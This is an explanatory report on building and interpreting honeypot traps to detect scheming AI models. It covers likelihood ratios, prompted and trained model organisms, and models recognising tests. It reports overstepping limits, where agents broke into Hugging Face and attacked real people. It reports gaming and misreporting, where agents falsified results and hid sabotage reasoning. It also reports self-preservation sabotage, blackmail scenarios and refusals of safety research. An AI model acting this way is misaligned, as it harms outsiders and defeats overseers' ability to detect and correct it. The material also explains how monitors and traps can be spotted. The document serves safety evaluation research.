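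Most of the agents seemed to be after a passing score. METR examined the stated reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the program that would score them, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, 66 in shared logins or computing resources, and 21 in helping other agents. The categories overlap, and none of METR's seven involves escape or copying weights. However, METR had AI agents do the sorting and didn't check the results in detail.

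In its technical report, OpenAI also describes the attack as a by-product of trying to solve the test, though it emphasizes the search for answers more and the scoring program less. Its account shows that the circumstances mattered a great deal, so a developer can't assign one attempt rate to a model and use it everywhere. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents could also become more likely to take part as their tasks got harder and they worked for longer. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded similar workarounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce attacks on outside systems more than a hundredfold.

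Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but ethical doubts rarely stopped them. Doubts did lead one agent to veto a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, which it considered manipulative, and another to avoid rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so we can infer little from the incident about how severe their misconduct could get.

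METR found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive people, but many were trying to fool the automatic scorer. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified results, all in small tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI disagrees about the effect and reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Either way, an agent may try to falsify its records without a long-term plan against its developer.

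The incident also suggests that attempts at privilege escalation had a good chance of succeeding. Agents had gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service in late June. A security tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It has since expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and believes the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

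The three misconfigured exercises that Anthropic disclosed in July are weaker evidence about attempts, because the Claude models may have believed the real systems they entered were simulated.

The 122 runs by the UK's AI Security Institute come closer to giving a rate. An agent acted against real targets in ten of them, or about 8%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, and it applies only to that hacking challenge and mix of models. In a separate set of hacking tests, covered in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, the institute counted any attempt to reach the goal by a forbidden or out-of-scope action as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Those figures may include much milder acts than an attack on a real company.

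All of these rates come from tests in which the agent's job was to break into something, so they probably overstate how often it would break rules in ordinary work. But misconduct also occurs outside hacking tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. These incidents show that the behaviour recurs, but calculating a rate would also require a count of the runs without incidents.

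### Overeager agents and patient schemers

A developer that ranked threats only by how often they had already happened would build many traps for overeager rule-breaking, in which a task is blocked and a workaround is tempting, and few or none that give a model a chance to steal its own weights. Agents have repeatedly taken access that nobody gave them to finish a task, and in the Hugging Face case they did real damage. The incidents described here include no comparable attempt by a model to steal its own weights.

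One problem with relying on past incidents is that developers already know agents break rules when a task blocks them. More traps of this kind can measure how far an agent will go or whether new training has helped, but catching another agent would hardly be surprising. The larger problem is that past incidents are weak evidence about a patient schemer, a model that has a hidden goal and waits for an opportunity with very good odds. Such a model might behave perfectly in a hacking test because winning the test would not advance its goal. Incidents caused by overeagerness would happen whether or not any model was scheming, so their number is a poor guide to how likely a model is to attempt weight theft.

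Anthropic acknowledges that, to avoid being caught, a misaligned model might not misbehave at all, or might do so only in ways that stay unnoticed for many months after release. Good behaviour in important work would then not be sufficient evidence of alignment. Anthropic considers this strategy very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, because they were not good enough at hiding their intentions to avoid every slip.

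That reply gets weaker as models improve, because a clean record is much less reassuring when the model is better at keeping secrets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is a patient schemer. If such a model would have had an 80% chance of giving itself away by now, a clean record lowers the developer's estimate to about 1%. If the chance of a slip was 10%, the same record lowers the estimate only to about 4.5%.

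The incidents justify more traps for overeager action than a developer might have planned before July 2026, but they don't justify dropping the traps for weight theft. Rogue internal deployment should probably still come first, because an overeager agent might launch an unmonitored copy of itself to get around a usage limit, and a schemer might do the same to escape oversight. A developer can test for both motives with two versions of the trap, only one of which makes the copy useful for the assigned task.

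## What makes a trap informative

A trap is informative when scheming models respond to it differently from other models. Statisticians measure that difference with a likelihood ratio. If every model would take the bait, or none would, the developer learns nothing about whether the tested model is scheming, even if the trap stages the right threat.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a result is the probability of getting it from a scheming model, divided by the probability of getting it from any other model:

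likelihood ratio = P(result | scheming) / P(result | not scheming)

The developer multiplies the pre-test odds that the model is scheming by the ratio to get the odds after the test, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is a schemer, and that 30% of schemers would take a certain trap, compared with 0.1% of other models. If the model takes the trap, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.001 = 300, which raises the odds of scheming from 1:9 to 300:9, a probability of about 97%. If the model doesn't take it, the ratio is 0.7 / 0.999, or about 0.7. The odds then fall to 0.7:9, which lowers the probability only to about 7%.

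A count helps explain the lopsided result. Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 100 are schemers. Thirty of the schemers take the bait, and so does about one of the other 900, so nearly every hit comes from a schemer. But the 969 or so models that pass still include 70 schemers. A developer that uses such a trap should therefore expect a pass about 97% of the time, and a pass should reduce its worry only slightly.

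The two rates affect the trap's value in different ways. The figures below are again invented, and all start from a 10% chance of scheming.

| Schemers that take the bait | Other models that take it | Chance of scheming after a hit | Chance of scheming after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | 97% | 7.2% |
| 30% | 3% | 53% | 7.4% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 99% | 1.1% |
| 3% | 0.1% | 77% | 9.7% |

How often non-scheming models take the bait mostly determines how strongly a hit suggests scheming. If they take it 3% of the time, a developer who sees a hit can be little more than 50% confident that the model is a schemer. How often schemers take the bait mostly determines how strongly a pass suggests innocence, and a pass is only really reassuring if almost every schemer would have taken it. Designers can therefore make hits more informative by removing innocent reasons for taking the bait, and passes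 more informative by making the bait more tempting or believable to schemers.

The starting probability matters too. Someone who began at 1% would be at about 75% after the same hit, and might reasonably want more evidence before withdrawing a model. There is no agreed starting figure. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives about 15% for the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold, down from a guess of about 25% in 2022. Starting from 15%, the probability in the example rises to about 98% after a hit or falls to about 11% after a pass.

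### Hits from role-play

Developers can't measure the first rate directly, because nobody has a set of confirmed schemers to test. They can get closer to measuring the second by testing current models and finding out why they misbehave. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) did this in *Gram* with Google DeepMind's Gemini models. They simulated 17 scenarios that gave an agent some incentive to commit sabotage, and the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs.

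The scenarios come in two groups. Some involve instrumental goals, such as staying in operation or gaining power, which would be useful for almost any other goal. A misaligned model would have its own reason to commit sabotage in these scenarios. The others involve implicit constraints, where sabotage would help with a legitimate task but the user clearly wouldn't want it. Sabotage in this second group is much easier to explain without a hidden goal.

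Gram is a modified version of Petri, the simulation tool that the UK's AI Security Institute used in its case study. In both, an auditor model runs the simulated world. Petri's usual auditor tries to draw out particular kinds of behaviour, and sometimes writes the start of the agent's response, including misaligned reasoning. What the agent does next is poor evidence of what it would have done by itself. The Google DeepMind team therefore told one version of its auditor only to simulate the setting and observe. A second version actively tried to provoke misconduct, which is called red-teaming, and the rate rose to as much as 8%.

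A trap that produces more hits is not necessarily better. Suppose that none of these hits came from a hidden goal, which is close to the team's own reading, and that 30% of schemers would misbehave under either auditor. If we treat the rates per run as rates across models, a hit with the neutral auditor would raise the chance that a model is scheming from 10% to about 57%, while a hit with the red-teaming auditor would raise it only to about 29%. The red-teaming auditor would have to get 96% of schemers to misbehave for its hits to be as informative.

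The team found two main causes of the misbehaviour. One was role-play, in which Gemini took a scenario to be fiction and played along, sometimes as the misaligned AI that the story seemed to call for. The other was excessive goal-seeking, in which it pursued an assigned goal past unstated limits. This goal-seeking seemed to get stronger in more capable models. Lindner and colleagues call both causes "overeagerness", a term that usually means only breaking a limit to finish a task.

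To find the causes, the team built an investigator agent, an AI system that runs experiments on a transcript in which a model misbehaved. The agent first rebuilds the situation as a fixed scenario and adjusts it until the misbehaviour recurs reliably. It then proposes explanations, removes one element at a time, and reruns the scenario to see whether the rate of misbehaviour changes.

In one case, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it, and sometimes acted to preserve itself. When the investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the sabotage rate fell from 6.2% to 0.2%. It fell further when they also removed wording that described the agent as "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment".

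Gemini stopped misbehaving once the threat was gone, which could mean either that it had a real survival goal or that it was playing a part. A sentence about wiping weights threatens the model, but it also strongly hints that the model is in a story about a rebellious AI. The second edit fits role-play better, because calling a model powerful does not threaten its survival.

A designer can distinguish the explanations better by making several changes and looking at the pattern of results. The predictions in this table are judgements, and real models may have mixed motives.

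| Change to the trap | If the cause is role-play | If the cause is overeager action | If the cause is a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace dramatic wording with ordinary office language | Rate falls | Little change | Little change |
| Add a permitted way to finish the task | Little change | Rate falls | Little change |
| Make the bait useless for the task | Little change | Rate falls | Little change |
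| Remove a threat to replace the model | Rate falls | Little change | Rate falls if the goal requires survival |

More generally, Lindner and colleagues found that making the simulation more realistic and removing nudges to misbehave tended to bring sabotage close to zero. This is good news about Gemini, but the original cases of sabotage are still informative. One of the researchers argues that a model whose behaviour depends too heavily on trigger phrases is effectively misaligned, because people will not manage to keep every such phrase out of its work. An agent in a real company could easily read a memo about its own replacement, for example. The same researcher is also unsure how much being willing to play a misaligned AI differs from being one small push away from misalignment.

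### Scheming against overeager action

A trap can provide good evidence of one kind of misconduct but poor evidence of another. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer thinks its model has a 10% chance of being a schemer, a 30% chance of being merely overeager, and a 60% chance of being neither. A forbidden login would make the assigned task much quicker. If 30% of schemers, 20% of overeager models and 0.1% of the rest would use it, a hit raises the chance of scheming only to about 33%, and overeagerness is the most likely explanation.

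Now suppose the login is useless for the task, so that only 0.5% of overeager models would try it. If schemers are as likely to try it as before, a hit raises the chance that the model is a schemer to about 93%. The whole improvement comes from removing a reason that other models had for taking the bait.

How much harm an action would do is a bad guide to its motive. In the most serious of the UK institute's July 2026 cases, Mythos 5, a Claude model, attacked real people outside a hacking exercise while claiming that they were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and added increasing evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Given enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked whether an attack would hurt someone, but it kept attacking when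 it returned to the task. In 3 of 25 runs, it continued even after the researchers added an explicit note against attacking.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. The model gave many bad arguments about whether the target was real, all supporting the conclusion that let it carry on. They think the underlying drive was probably to complete the task, though they say this is hard to establish. In 100 further simulated scenarios, six of the eight models they tested attacked an outside party at least occasionally, so the behaviour wasn't peculiar to one model.

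This case makes it harder to dismiss a hit just because the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Tests of Gemini suggest that some models misbehave because they think nothing is real. But the people Mythos 5 attacked in July were real, and OpenAI has found claims that the situation is simulated in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work is real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

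The two findings are compatible if the developer asks separately whether each hit shows that the model has a hidden goal and whether it shows that the model could cause harm. If the model says it believes the situation is simulated, the case for a hidden goal is weaker. The case that it could cause harm is weakened much less, because the model might wrongly form the same belief during real work. Such a hit may justify tighter permissions without being enough evidence to call the model a schemer.

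### Traps in real safety code

In May 2026, Google DeepMind also described honeypots designed to give models fewer innocent reasons to misbehave. The team criticised earlier tests for putting models in extreme situations, such as facing imminent shutdown with no harmless way out, where a model might misbehave because it was following instructions or playing a role. Its own honeypots are coding tasks in the company's real alignment research code. The team planted no weaknesses in the code because the tasks themselves gave the model a chance to do damage.

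The honeypots have two setups. In code review, a model receives a series of changes to a safety codebase, checks them for mistakes, fixes any bugs and suggests optimisations. It could slip new bugs into the changes it proposes. In agentic coding, an agent works in a sealed environment with the usual programming tools on a task such as adding a feature. It could use the task as cover for sabotage.

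In one of the review tasks, the changes include an upgrade to the company's model for detecting scheming. A schemer that recognised what the code was for would have an obvious reason to invent an excuse and go back to the weaker detector. An honest reviewer has no such reason but could still object to the upgrade on technical grounds, so someone has to judge whether the objection is sound.

The team tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 3.0 Pro Preview and 3.0 Flash, and none of them schemed without special prompting. The team then tried ten "agency" prompts, which encouraged a model to pursue goals persistently or think about its own situation, without giving it a hidden goal. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed, and only with two of the prompts, both optimised for situational awareness. That model was generally more willing to play a role and take risks, while 3.0 Pro Preview needed a lot of nudging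 and often ignored the prompts.

Models schemed more when the team gave them an explicit hidden goal, such as getting legal personhood for language models. For every model and kind of prompt, scheming rates were highest in tasks where the model worked on code that monitors models like itself. The team concludes that models scheme more when the opportunity is better. If real schemers resemble the prompted ones in this respect, traps in monitoring code should catch more of them, and passing such a trap should be more reassuring. Code full of references to scheming may also encourage role-play, although the team found that the tasks themselves rarely made models suspect a test.

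According to the team, a hit on one of these traps by an unprompted model would be strong evidence of misalignment. The bait's irrelevance to the assigned task supports this, as does the lack of hits from ordinary models. That lack of hits does much less to show what a pass means, because a careful schemer might also avoid a trap that no ordinary model takes. To find out whether the trap can catch anything, a developer needs to test it on a model that is trying to misbehave.

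### What makes prompted models take the bait

A developer can quickly test a trap on a prompted model organism, which is an ordinary model with instructions that give it a bad goal. If the organism never takes the trap, the trap is probably too well hidden or not worth taking, and the developer can fix or discard it. Google DeepMind's traps passed this check. On every one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed more often when given both a goal prompt and an agency prompt than when given neither.

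*AutoHoney* uses prompted organisms to find out which features of a trap matter. It creates conflicts between the model's goal and its task through the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the task), documents planted for the model to find, and cues inside the code. It varies how hard each version pushes the model towards its goal, then changes parts of the setup by hand and compares the results across several leading models.

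Three features strongly predicted scheming: whether the model had a goal, how intense the threat to it was, and the scope of the task. Urgency had only a limited effect. A designer with limited resources can probably spend less time on deadlines and angry messages from managers and more on giving the agent a task of the right scope. Having a goal mattered more than what the goal was. Telling the model to promote mechanical pencils produced substantial scheming, as did goals of environmental advocacy and library funding.

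Ruan and colleagues also found that an explicit long-term goal was the strongest cause of scheming in *SchemeArena*. All five of their agents schemed at high rates when given one. Hints about strategy helped agents turn scheming thoughts into actions. The Qwen models schemed in nearly every run after a light hint, whereas OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to scheme at similarly high rates. These models are fairly old, and the scenarios were ones where some model had already schemed, so the ordering of the causes is more useful than the rates.

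The studies agree less about pressure. One form of pressure in *SchemeArena*, a warning that the agent would be decommissioned and replaced if it failed, often led agents to reason about scheming without acting on it. In *AutoHoney*, agents schemed more when threats were more intense, and the Gemini spreadsheet case also depended on a threat. The results may differ because the studies defined threats or scheming differently. A developer that scores thoughts and actions separately can at least tell whether its own trap produces scheming thoughts or scheming actions.

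A strong threat can also make a trap less informative. Organisms with a bad goal take such a trap more often, but the Gemini result suggests that models without such a goal may too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a threat raises the rate among schemers from 30% to 60% and the rate among other models from 0.1% to 2%. The trap now catches twice as many schemers, but the likelihood ratio of a hit falls from 300 to 30. A designer should therefore test every change on the same model with and without the bad goal, and judge it by both rates.

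### Prompted model organisms as stand-ins

A model organism that takes a trap shows only that the trap works on that organism. To estimate what share of real schemers would take it, the developer has to assume that they behave like the organism, and there are good reasons to doubt this.

The most basic worry is that the prompted model organism may just be following instructions. Someone deliberately gave it its goal, whereas a schemer has a goal that its developer doesn't endorse. The mechanical pencils example strengthens this worry, because a model that will scheme for pencils or for libraries seems to treat whatever goal it reads as its assignment. But *AutoHoney*'s result is also consistent with another explanation, that almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to resist monitoring.

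A real schemer would also have no note stating its goal. It would have to remember the goal, or work it out again, in the middle of a long task about something else. It might be much more patient than a model that has just been told what matters most. But it might also know its goal better and find opportunities that a model new to the role would miss. The rate measured with prompted organisms could therefore be too high or too low. The goal and agency prompts also caused most of the suspicion of a test in Google DeepMind's honeypots, so the organism may not see the trap as the ordinary model does.

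One alternative is to train the bad goal into the model. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic did something similar in January 2026 to check the company's alignment audit. A person working with an automated auditing agent correctly identified three models that Anthropic had trained as saboteurs, and flagged neither of two benign ones. The check covered both halves of the likelihood ratio, which few such checks do, but it used very few models. An audit that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both of these a quarter of the time. Anthropic also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is little evidence that the audit would catch a model that does.

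Training can also damage a model organism in ways unrelated to its bad goal. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested a set of publicly available organisms and found that most had less coherent preferences than the models they were made from, and often followed instructions less well. Some also brought up their training material unprompted. In one group, 15.2% of 18,584 responses mentioned a fictional AI system or company from the training documents. A real schemer would presumably not do this, so a trap that catches such an organism might miss a competent schemer.

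Commenters on the post dispute how bad the damage is. One of the organisms' developers said that they had deliberately trained the models without reasoning, which probably explained why the models' reasoning looked broken. Another reader thought that many of the lower scores were what one would expect from models trained to be poetic or to flatter people. Still, prompting avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model's weights, though it leaves an artificial instruction visible in the prompt.

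Arcadia Alignment separates a model organism's severity, meaning how strongly and reliably it shows the bad behaviour, from its realism. A severe organism is enough to check that a trap isn't broken, but estimating how a real schemer would respond requires a realistic one. The post *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case, natural and constructed organisms. Worst-case organisms are as hard as possible for a safety technique to handle, natural ones show how a problem could arise in ordinary training, and constructed ones are built to have the trait researchers want to study. Prompted organisms are closest to the constructed kind. They don't provide a worst case, since a real schemer could easily be more cautious.

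*Three types of model organism* argues that researchers can be more confident in a behaviour if it appears in organisms built by independent methods. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* also suggests using diverse organisms to answer the complaint that they are unrealistic. A developer could give one copy of a model its goal in the system prompt, let a second find the goal in a document, and train the goal into a third. If all three take the trap, the result depends less on the quirks of any one method. They could still share a weakness that a real schemer lacks, such as impatience.

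A hit is useful even if the organisms are an imperfect stand-in for real schemers. In the invented example, suppose that organisms take the trap 30% of the time but real schemers would do so only 3% of the time. A hit still raises the probability of scheming from 10% to about 77%. A pass lowers it only to 9.7%, not to the 7.2% the developer would calculate from the organisms' rate. An error in that rate therefore weakens the reassurance from a pass more than the alarm from a hit. As one reader of *Three types of model organism* puts it, organisms can show that a failure exists but can never rule it out.

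### Finishing another model's sabotage

The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a different way to get more from a test than a series of passes. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a follow-up to its earlier case study, the institute tested early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 before their release, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The models again acted as research agents inside an AI company, this time in 297 scenarios, and each had to complete a whole task without human help.

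The institute found no unprompted sabotage. A model graded the transcripts and flagged a few runs, but human reviewers traced every flag to a mistake by the grader. In the earlier study, Souly and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research they considered inappropriate or concerning, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. This makes the newer models' lack of sabotage a little more informative, because a model that refuses the task never reaches the bait.

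In the second test, the institute had another model produce realistic sabotage attempts, with reasoning and actions. The institute cut these off at various points and gave the unfinished attempts to the tested models as if they were the models' own history. A well-behaved model should point out the problem and correct it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

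Mythos Preview was also more likely to cover up what it was doing. When the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on with it, Mythos Preview's reasoning disagreed with its output 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. When the two disagreed, the model thought about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. The institute doesn't know what causes the difference between models.

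Continuing sabotage is less direct evidence of scheming than starting it. In an unprompted test, the model has to notice the opportunity, decide to take it and work out how, whereas in a continuation test another model has already done all three. A language model tends to produce text consistent with what came before, so it may carry on with a bad plan much as it would a good one. It might also treat the earlier steps as approved. Both tendencies would make models with no hidden goal continue sabotage more often, which would lower the likelihood ratio of a hit.

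How often schemers would continue sabotage is also uncertain. A real schemer might refuse to continue a plan that served a goal other than its own, or one so clumsy that it expected to be caught. UK AISI thinks that models that continue sabotage may be more likely to start it in situations the unprompted tests don't cover, but says the relationship remains unclear. The rates of 0% for Opus 4.7 and 7% for Mythos Preview therefore don't establish whether either model is a schemer. As with every pass in these tests, a model may also have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

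The continuation test is more direct evidence about a different danger. Some companies may use several models on the same research project, and one could inherit a task that another had already begun to sabotage. The test measures whether the second model reports the sabotage or continues it. The developer would need to test a larger set of handovers, based on how its own teams pass work between models, before it could treat 7% as the rate to expect in practice.

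## How a model's suspicion of being tested affects the choice

A model that suspects a trap may behave well for that reason alone, so developers have to consider beforehand how suspicious each trap will make the model. Suspicion is hardest to avoid when testing for the gravest threats. For example, agents rarely come across an unguarded route to their own weights in real work, so a model that finds one has reason to think somebody put it there, even if everything around it looks real.

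Suppose that in a year a model meets an apparent chance to copy its weights ten times in real work and 1,000 times in tests. If it knew those numbers, it would be about 99% sure that any such chance was a test. But if the model edits monitoring code 100,000 times in real work and testers add 1,000 staged edits, only about 1% of the edits are tests. A model won't know the exact counts, but a rough idea of what its work usually involves would be enough to make it suspicious of a chance to copy its weights and not of a chance to edit monitoring code.

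### UK AISI's case study

In the UK institute's April 2026 case study, Souly and colleagues looked for both sabotage and suspicion of being tested in the same runs. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 Preview, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each scenario combined four factors: the purpose of the research, its method, whether it threatened to replace the model, and whether a user was present.

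The institute confirmed no instances of sabotage, but Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% without reasoning and 36.3% with it. These figures include passing and hypothetical mentions, and the models often went on to do the task as if it were real, so a mention doesn't show that suspicion changed what the model did.

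GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning. That makes the count of zero almost meaningless, since a model may mention its suspicion only in its reasoning. *Propensity Inference* (2026) faced the same difficulty and measured unprompted awareness only in models whose reasoning was consistently readable.

The simulation's design can also hide suspicion. In Petri, the model that runs the scenario can return to an earlier point and try again, and it often does so after the tested model refuses or says that it may be in a test. The last attempt therefore tends to contain fewer mentions of testing than the earlier ones, and a developer who kept only that attempt would overestimate how convincing the trap was. Souly and colleagues measured suspicion separately for the last attempt, for any attempt and as an average over all attempts.

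### The task and the environment

A model can become suspicious because of the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, or because of the task itself. To separate the two causes, Souly and colleagues collected records of Claude Code doing real, ordinary work for the institute's staff. They had a model summarise each job, then ran the same jobs in their simulation so that only the environment differed.

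They then showed each model one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was more likely to be a test. Most did worse than chance (50%), and the best, Opus 4.5 Preview, was right 62% of the time. So on ordinary tasks, the models could barely tell the simulation from real use.

The sabotage scenarios ran in the same simulation, yet the models could tell them from real work. They often cited the sensitive situation and high stakes to explain their answers. UK AISI concludes that it has mostly dealt with suspicion caused by the environment, but not suspicion caused by the task. The problem persists in newer models. All four Claude models in UK AISI's follow-up study, including Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, could reliably pick out its sabotage scenarios when prompted.

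Anthropic's Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The rate was highest in scenarios most relevant to losing control of a model, such as those about resisting shutdown.

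If a model suspects a test because the environment looks fake, the developer can fix this with better tools, more careful simulation or a copy of its real codebase. More realism won't remove suspicion caused by the task itself, because the situation would be unusual even if it were real. The developer can only plant a different opportunity, such as one that comes up more often in the agent's real work.

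Souly and colleagues note that a model's behaviour in a test is still a reasonable guide if the model gets the same mix of tasks in real use, because it should then be about as suspicious in both. The real transcripts in their comparison came from everyday coding at a government institute, not safety research at an AI company. Some of what gave the sabotage scenarios away might therefore be normal at a company whose agents work on safety every day. An outside tester may have more trouble with this kind of suspicion than the company would.

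### Measuring suspicion that a model doesn't mention

Researchers commonly measure evaluation awareness in two ways, which can give very different results. They either count how often a model brings up testing on its own (unprompted measures) or ask it whether a transcript comes from a test (prompted measures). They disagree about which type better predicts how a model will respond to a planted opportunity.

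The Google DeepMind researchers who built honeypots in real safety code measured only unprompted suspicion and found little. A reader asked why the UK institute had found so much more, and whether the researchers had tried showing the model a test transcript next to a real one. They hadn't, and expected that doing so would give higher numbers. But they argued that those numbers should be treated as an upper bound on awareness, possibly a loose one, because a model told that one of two transcripts is a test has a much easier task than a model that encounters a single test without warning. They also suspected that their tests really were more convincing, because they used Google's internal code while the UK institute had to approximate Anthropic's, and that Claude models are more aware of tests than Gemini models.

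The argument is a good reason not to read a prompted score as the share of runs in which the model was suspicious. But the score is an upper bound on that share only if the model tries to answer correctly. A scheming model might say that a test looked real so that the developer would keep using it.

Unprompted measures can undercount suspicion, because a model can be suspicious without writing it down. In the simulated hacking exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues ran after the July incident, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time. In some of those runs, the idea may have occurred to the model only when it was asked, so the share of runs in which suspicion could have affected its behaviour might be anywhere between 2%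 and 45%.

The measures can also rank models' awareness differently. Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned testing about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, but was as good or slightly better at recognising tests when prompted. If a new model mentions tests less often, that doesn't necessarily mean the developer's traps have become more convincing.

Training can change how often a model says it is being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a part of o3's training that was meant to improve its abilities. During that part, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it hadn't trained on any such tests. The paper uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story.

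One of OpenAI's tests gives a model an incentive to falsify logs. Between the end of that stage of training and the model's release, metagaming in this test fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to reveal its reasoning about oversight. In real use, OpenAI's reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations.

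Researchers can also look for awareness inside the model. They train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this worked to some extent in all six models studied. At the best layer of each model, the probe scored a random test prompt above a random ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that the models contain information about the difference, but not that this information affects their behavior.

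Probe scores are a poor way to compare models. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) finds that the ranking of models changes with the wording of the prompts used to build the probe. Averaging over many different prompts can correct this, but adding more test questions can't. Anthropic also looks for unspoken awareness of being tested, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers attempts to suppress that awareness inside the model.

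### Suspicion that goes with misconduct

Suspicion usually reduces scheming in *AutoHoney*'s traps, but some models misbehaved even though they recognised the test. A developer therefore can't assume that suspicion always improves behaviour and treat the misconduct rate in tests as a minimum for real use.

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team investigated why this happens with Gemini, using three public sets of tests. In one, a model must complete a clinic's patient records before an audit and can invent the missing data. In another, it can win a guessing game by opening the file that contains the answer. The third lets it blackmail an executive who is about to delete it. A second model read Gemini's full reasoning and picked out the runs where Gemini clearly thought the situation was contrived. Gemini behaved unethically in those runs almost as often as it did overall.

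That average combined opposite tendencies. When Gemini thought it had found a trap, it avoided unethical actions, and when it thought it was in a safety test, it took fewer of them. But it took more when it thought the situation was a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. A model that recognizes that a scenario is fake can therefore misbehave more or less than it would in real work, so the test result isn't a reliable minimum or maximum for its real misconduct.

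Google DeepMind has no direct evidence that these beliefs caused Gemini's behaviour. Gemini might have decided to cheat first and called the situation a puzzle afterwards. The team doubts this, because most tests grade a model's actions, not its stated reasons, so an excuse would gain it little. For Claude, the team cites better evidence of a causal effect, from an Anthropic experiment. When researchers altered the model's internal activity so that it mentioned testing less, its misconduct increased.

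Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar split in their 100 hacking scenarios. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its command results were fabricated, yet it tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise in 32%. Models that suspected an alignment test, however, generally held back.

A model's suspicion of being tested makes it hard to tell whether newer models have improved. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Opus 5 did so in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none, but these later Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the drop to better alignment. A developer that reused the same traps for each new model could see the same drop and wrongly conclude that its training was working.

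Recording what the model thought the situation was for is more useful than recording only whether it seemed suspicious. If a model passes after identifying a safety test, the result is very weak evidence of what it would do in real work.

### Horizon3's study of AI attackers

A computer security study suggests that models take bait whether or not they recognise it. *Hacking the Hackers*, a white paper from the security vendor Horizon3.ai, summarises the research by Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026). They showed 21 models 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as lists of files and server logs, and asked them to mark what they would attack and what looked like a trap. The models fell for 78.5% of the traps, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers in an earlier study.

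When a model named a trap in its reasoning, it still marked the trap for attack 73.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73%, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised only 10% and fell for 68%. Across all the models, recognising traps had almost no relationship to avoiding them (a correlation of 0.08). Horizon3 advises companies to plant obvious bait widely.

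This is a vendor's finding about a narrow task. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, a generally favourable review, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) notes that each model got one fixed prompt and a single turn, with no tools or memory. The models only marked lines of text and never carried out an attack. The result also conflicts with a study by the security company Tracebit, in which telling AI attackers that there might be decoys sharply reduced their success, including that of Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody has yet explained why the results differ.

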